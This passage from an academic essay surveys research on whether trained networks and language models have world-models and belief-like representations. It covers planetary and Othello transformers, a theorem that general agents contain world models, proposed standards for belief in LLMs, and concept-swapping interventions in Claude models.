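People who understand how something works can usually answer new questions about it from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) base a test on this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train an already trained network a little further on a new task whose answers depend only on the state, look at how it extends those answers to new inputs, and repeat this with many such tasks. If the network organises its inputs by state, it should give the same answers to inputs that share a state, and often different answers to inputs in different states.

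In their main experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions predicted new positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained the network further on 100 small datasets, in each of which the correct answer was a simple function of this state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

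They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three did not include the distance. For a comparison system that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

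In the Othello test, each board position received a random label of 0 or 1. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for giving equal boards equal labels and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on games had not made the board more useful for new tasks, although the trained network nearly always chose legal moves.

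Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation in the networks' tendency to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The network may therefore have states, but fewer than there are boards, because it merges boards that its original task gave it little need to distinguish.

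The test is also imperfect evidence about the original network, because further training changes the weights and may not use the right state even if the network contains it. A poor result shows that the state does not guide how the network learns new tasks. This is still a serious failure for the formal models, since a proposition should keep its meaning when the agent faces a new question.

### What capable behaviour implies

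These experiments do not settle whether an agent could do well at many tasks without any world-model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, it could not.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state. Its policy is a fixed rule that chooses an action for each history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

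Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a certain next state. From the policy alone, we can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals, and we infer from each choice which goal is more likely to succeed. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with an unknown probability. We give a robot 100 presses and let it commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If the robot always picks the likelier goal, and switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without the robot ever stating one.

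The guarantee improves slowly as n grows. If P is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value when n is 101, and within 0.0075 when n is 10,001. There is no useful bound when n is 1. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

Real agents are often good at some goals and very bad at others, which violates the assumption. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

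The theorem concerns how the environment changes and provides little information about belief. Because the agent always sees the current state, it is never uncertain which state it is in, so each class of ∼ contains a single state. The agent might still be unsure how the environment works, but the method gives one estimate for each transition and doesn't show the agent's confidence or evidence. The theorem also doesn't distinguish impossible events from rare ones. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is almost 5 in 1,000, so the estimate could be zero.

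Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show how the agent uses its model or what it knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem's claim to agents that see only part of their environment. Such agents need a hypothesis space because their observations may fit several states.

### Standards for belief in language models

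For language models, the question is usually whether some internal structure marks sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling such a structure belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the structure marks sentences correctly on topics where we expect the network to have true beliefs.
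- **Coherence:** its verdicts are consistent, extend to "not", "and" and "or", and stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, for example for both cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the network relies on it, in the way an agent relies on its beliefs, to determine its output.

The first two are not enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested these probes on common facts and included sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected some property that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

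Too many properties satisfy coherence for it to single out truth. In a possible-worlds model, the sentences true at any one world are consistent, so "true at the world where the door is locked" is as coherent a property as "true". A probe that tests only for consistency could pick out either.

Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences in a network's activations can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Better methods might still find one rule that covers both.

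Coherence and uniformity together amount to the requirement that propositions have a fixed meaning. The use standard also requires the structure to have the right effects, which our five requirements leave implicit. We can test for those effects only by changing the structure. But none of the four standards requires a boundary between excluded and open worlds, and Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open whether beliefs must change in any particular way over time.

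### Changing a concept to see what follows

The strongest evidence about whether models use their internal representations comes from much larger networks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They can then swap two words' components in the activations without changing anything else.

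In one test, researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

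A further test shows why finding a representation isn't enough. The researchers used a separate method, a probe, to locate each intermediate concept, then split the result into word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but exchanging them changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the word directions fixed. Most of what the probe found therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

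Some evidence also supports a fixed meaning. The researchers replaced "France" with another country in the same way whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer was the top answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger exchange. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

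But these are concepts, and a belief requires a proposition. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" became active, but that doesn't mean the model believed anything about oranges. Even telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept more active than giving no instruction.

Not every task depended on the same representation. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read the question. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

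If a single ranking controlled everything the model did, the exchange should have changed its writing as well as its answers. The experiment shows that information about the language reaches different tasks by different paths. It doesn't show that the model normally has two conflicting beliefs, because all the tasks agreed before the researchers intervened. A formal model with one ranking can describe the normal case, but it wrongly predicts the intervention's effect.

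### Who chooses the worlds?

Each of these tests starts from a set of states that the researchers supply. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, so the hidden states they used were not the only possible ones. Probe results can also depend on how researchers describe a given state. In Othello, probes give different results when the pieces are labelled by colour than when they are labelled by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

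One reply is to count two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that follows. The Myhill–Nerode theorem applies this idea to possible continuations, and Shai and colleagues apply a similar one to probabilities to single out a smallest description of their sources. The researcher then no longer chooses how to divide the histories. This also avoids the problem with Othello boards, because it matters only which positions count as the same.

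The reply works when we know the source of the data, but it identifies the source's states, and the network's states may be different. The Othello networks seem to use a coarser division, grouping boards by their legal next moves. A network could also use a finer one. Suppose the robot's network distinguishes an unlocked door that is jammed from one that isn't, and we test it with only the worlds "locked" and "unlocked". It will behave differently in two cases that we count as the same, and we will record its better model as an error.

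Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing several candidate sets of states, as Vafa and colleagues did when they compared boards with sets of legal moves. They can't remove it, because they can only test candidates they have thought of. A low score should therefore lead us to reject the particular set tested, and only a long series of such failures would suggest that no set fits.

### Rival descriptions and changing answers

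Even after we fix the set of possible worlds, different beliefs can explain the same behaviour. If the robot stays at the end of the corridor, it may believe the door is locked and want to deliver its parcel, or believe the door is open and want to stay where it is. Theorems in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage derive an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices, if those choices meet certain conditions. Richens and colleagues object that we may be able to fit beliefs and desires in this way even to an agent that acts at random.

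Their own solution is to give the agent known goals and observe what it does. If it performs well on enough of them, they can infer the transition probabilities from its behavior. This recovers facts about the environment. To recover what the agent believes about the environment, they would have to assume that it acts almost optimally according to its own model, which presupposes that it has one.

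Interventions inside the network avoid some of this guesswork, but Richens and colleagues warn that they can be circular too. If we expect behaviour to change consistently when we alter a representation, we may already be assuming that the agent reasons with a causal model. This would be a serious worry if every intervention had the expected effect, but in the experiment with the Spanish passage, the exchange changed behaviour on some tasks and not others, so such a test can fail. We still can't infer the complete formal model from the results. Belief is not definable from statements about evidence, so even a full list of what a system has evidence for would not determine what it believes.

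Another objection is that a language model's apparent beliefs can change between equivalent wordings, which a formal model based on sets of worlds can't represent. Sometimes the measurement is at fault. The probes that failed on negated sentences had learned the wrong property, so we can infer little about the language model from their failure. The seating puzzles are harder to attribute to measurement error, because the language models' own answers changed between descriptions of the same situation.

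Herrmann and Levinstein reply that people are inconsistent too, and we still find it useful to attribute beliefs to them. This is reasonable if the inconsistencies are rare enough for the attributed beliefs to predict what the system does. Otherwise we could use a belief base, but it can represent almost any pattern of answers, so we learn less about the system when it fits.

### Evidence without a record

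Evidence is the hardest part of the formal models to find in a trained network. Evidence models derive a ranking of worlds from the evidence. To do the same for a language model, we would need to know which pieces of its training data support each world. But training combines all the data into the same weights, and even in a five-neuron Hebbian network we could not remove one observation by subtracting the weight changes it had caused.

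Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a network's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy instead, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet, and because true beliefs explain its success better than reasonable ones do. This choice suits their purpose, but a structure could then meet all four standards without any link between particular beliefs and particular evidence.

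We can, however, list the evidence in a prompt. We can also keep the weights fixed, restart the model with no memory of earlier conversations, and change one message at a time. Suppose we tell a language model that one courier found a door unlocked and another found it locked, and then that the first courier went to the wrong building. If the model keeps track of its evidence, its later answers and actions should match those of a model that received only the second report. We can then reverse the order of the reports, or have four couriers repeat a fifth one's message, and see which update rule comes closest to the model's behavior.

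Such a test measures only what the messages add to what the network learned in training. This suits a mixed formal model in which training supplies the initial ranking, with no record of the reasons for it, and the prompt supplies separate pieces of evidence. Van Benthem and colleagues' general models already allow a ranking to go beyond the evidence. To apply one to a language model, we would still have to show that the initial ranking stays the same from one prompt to the next.
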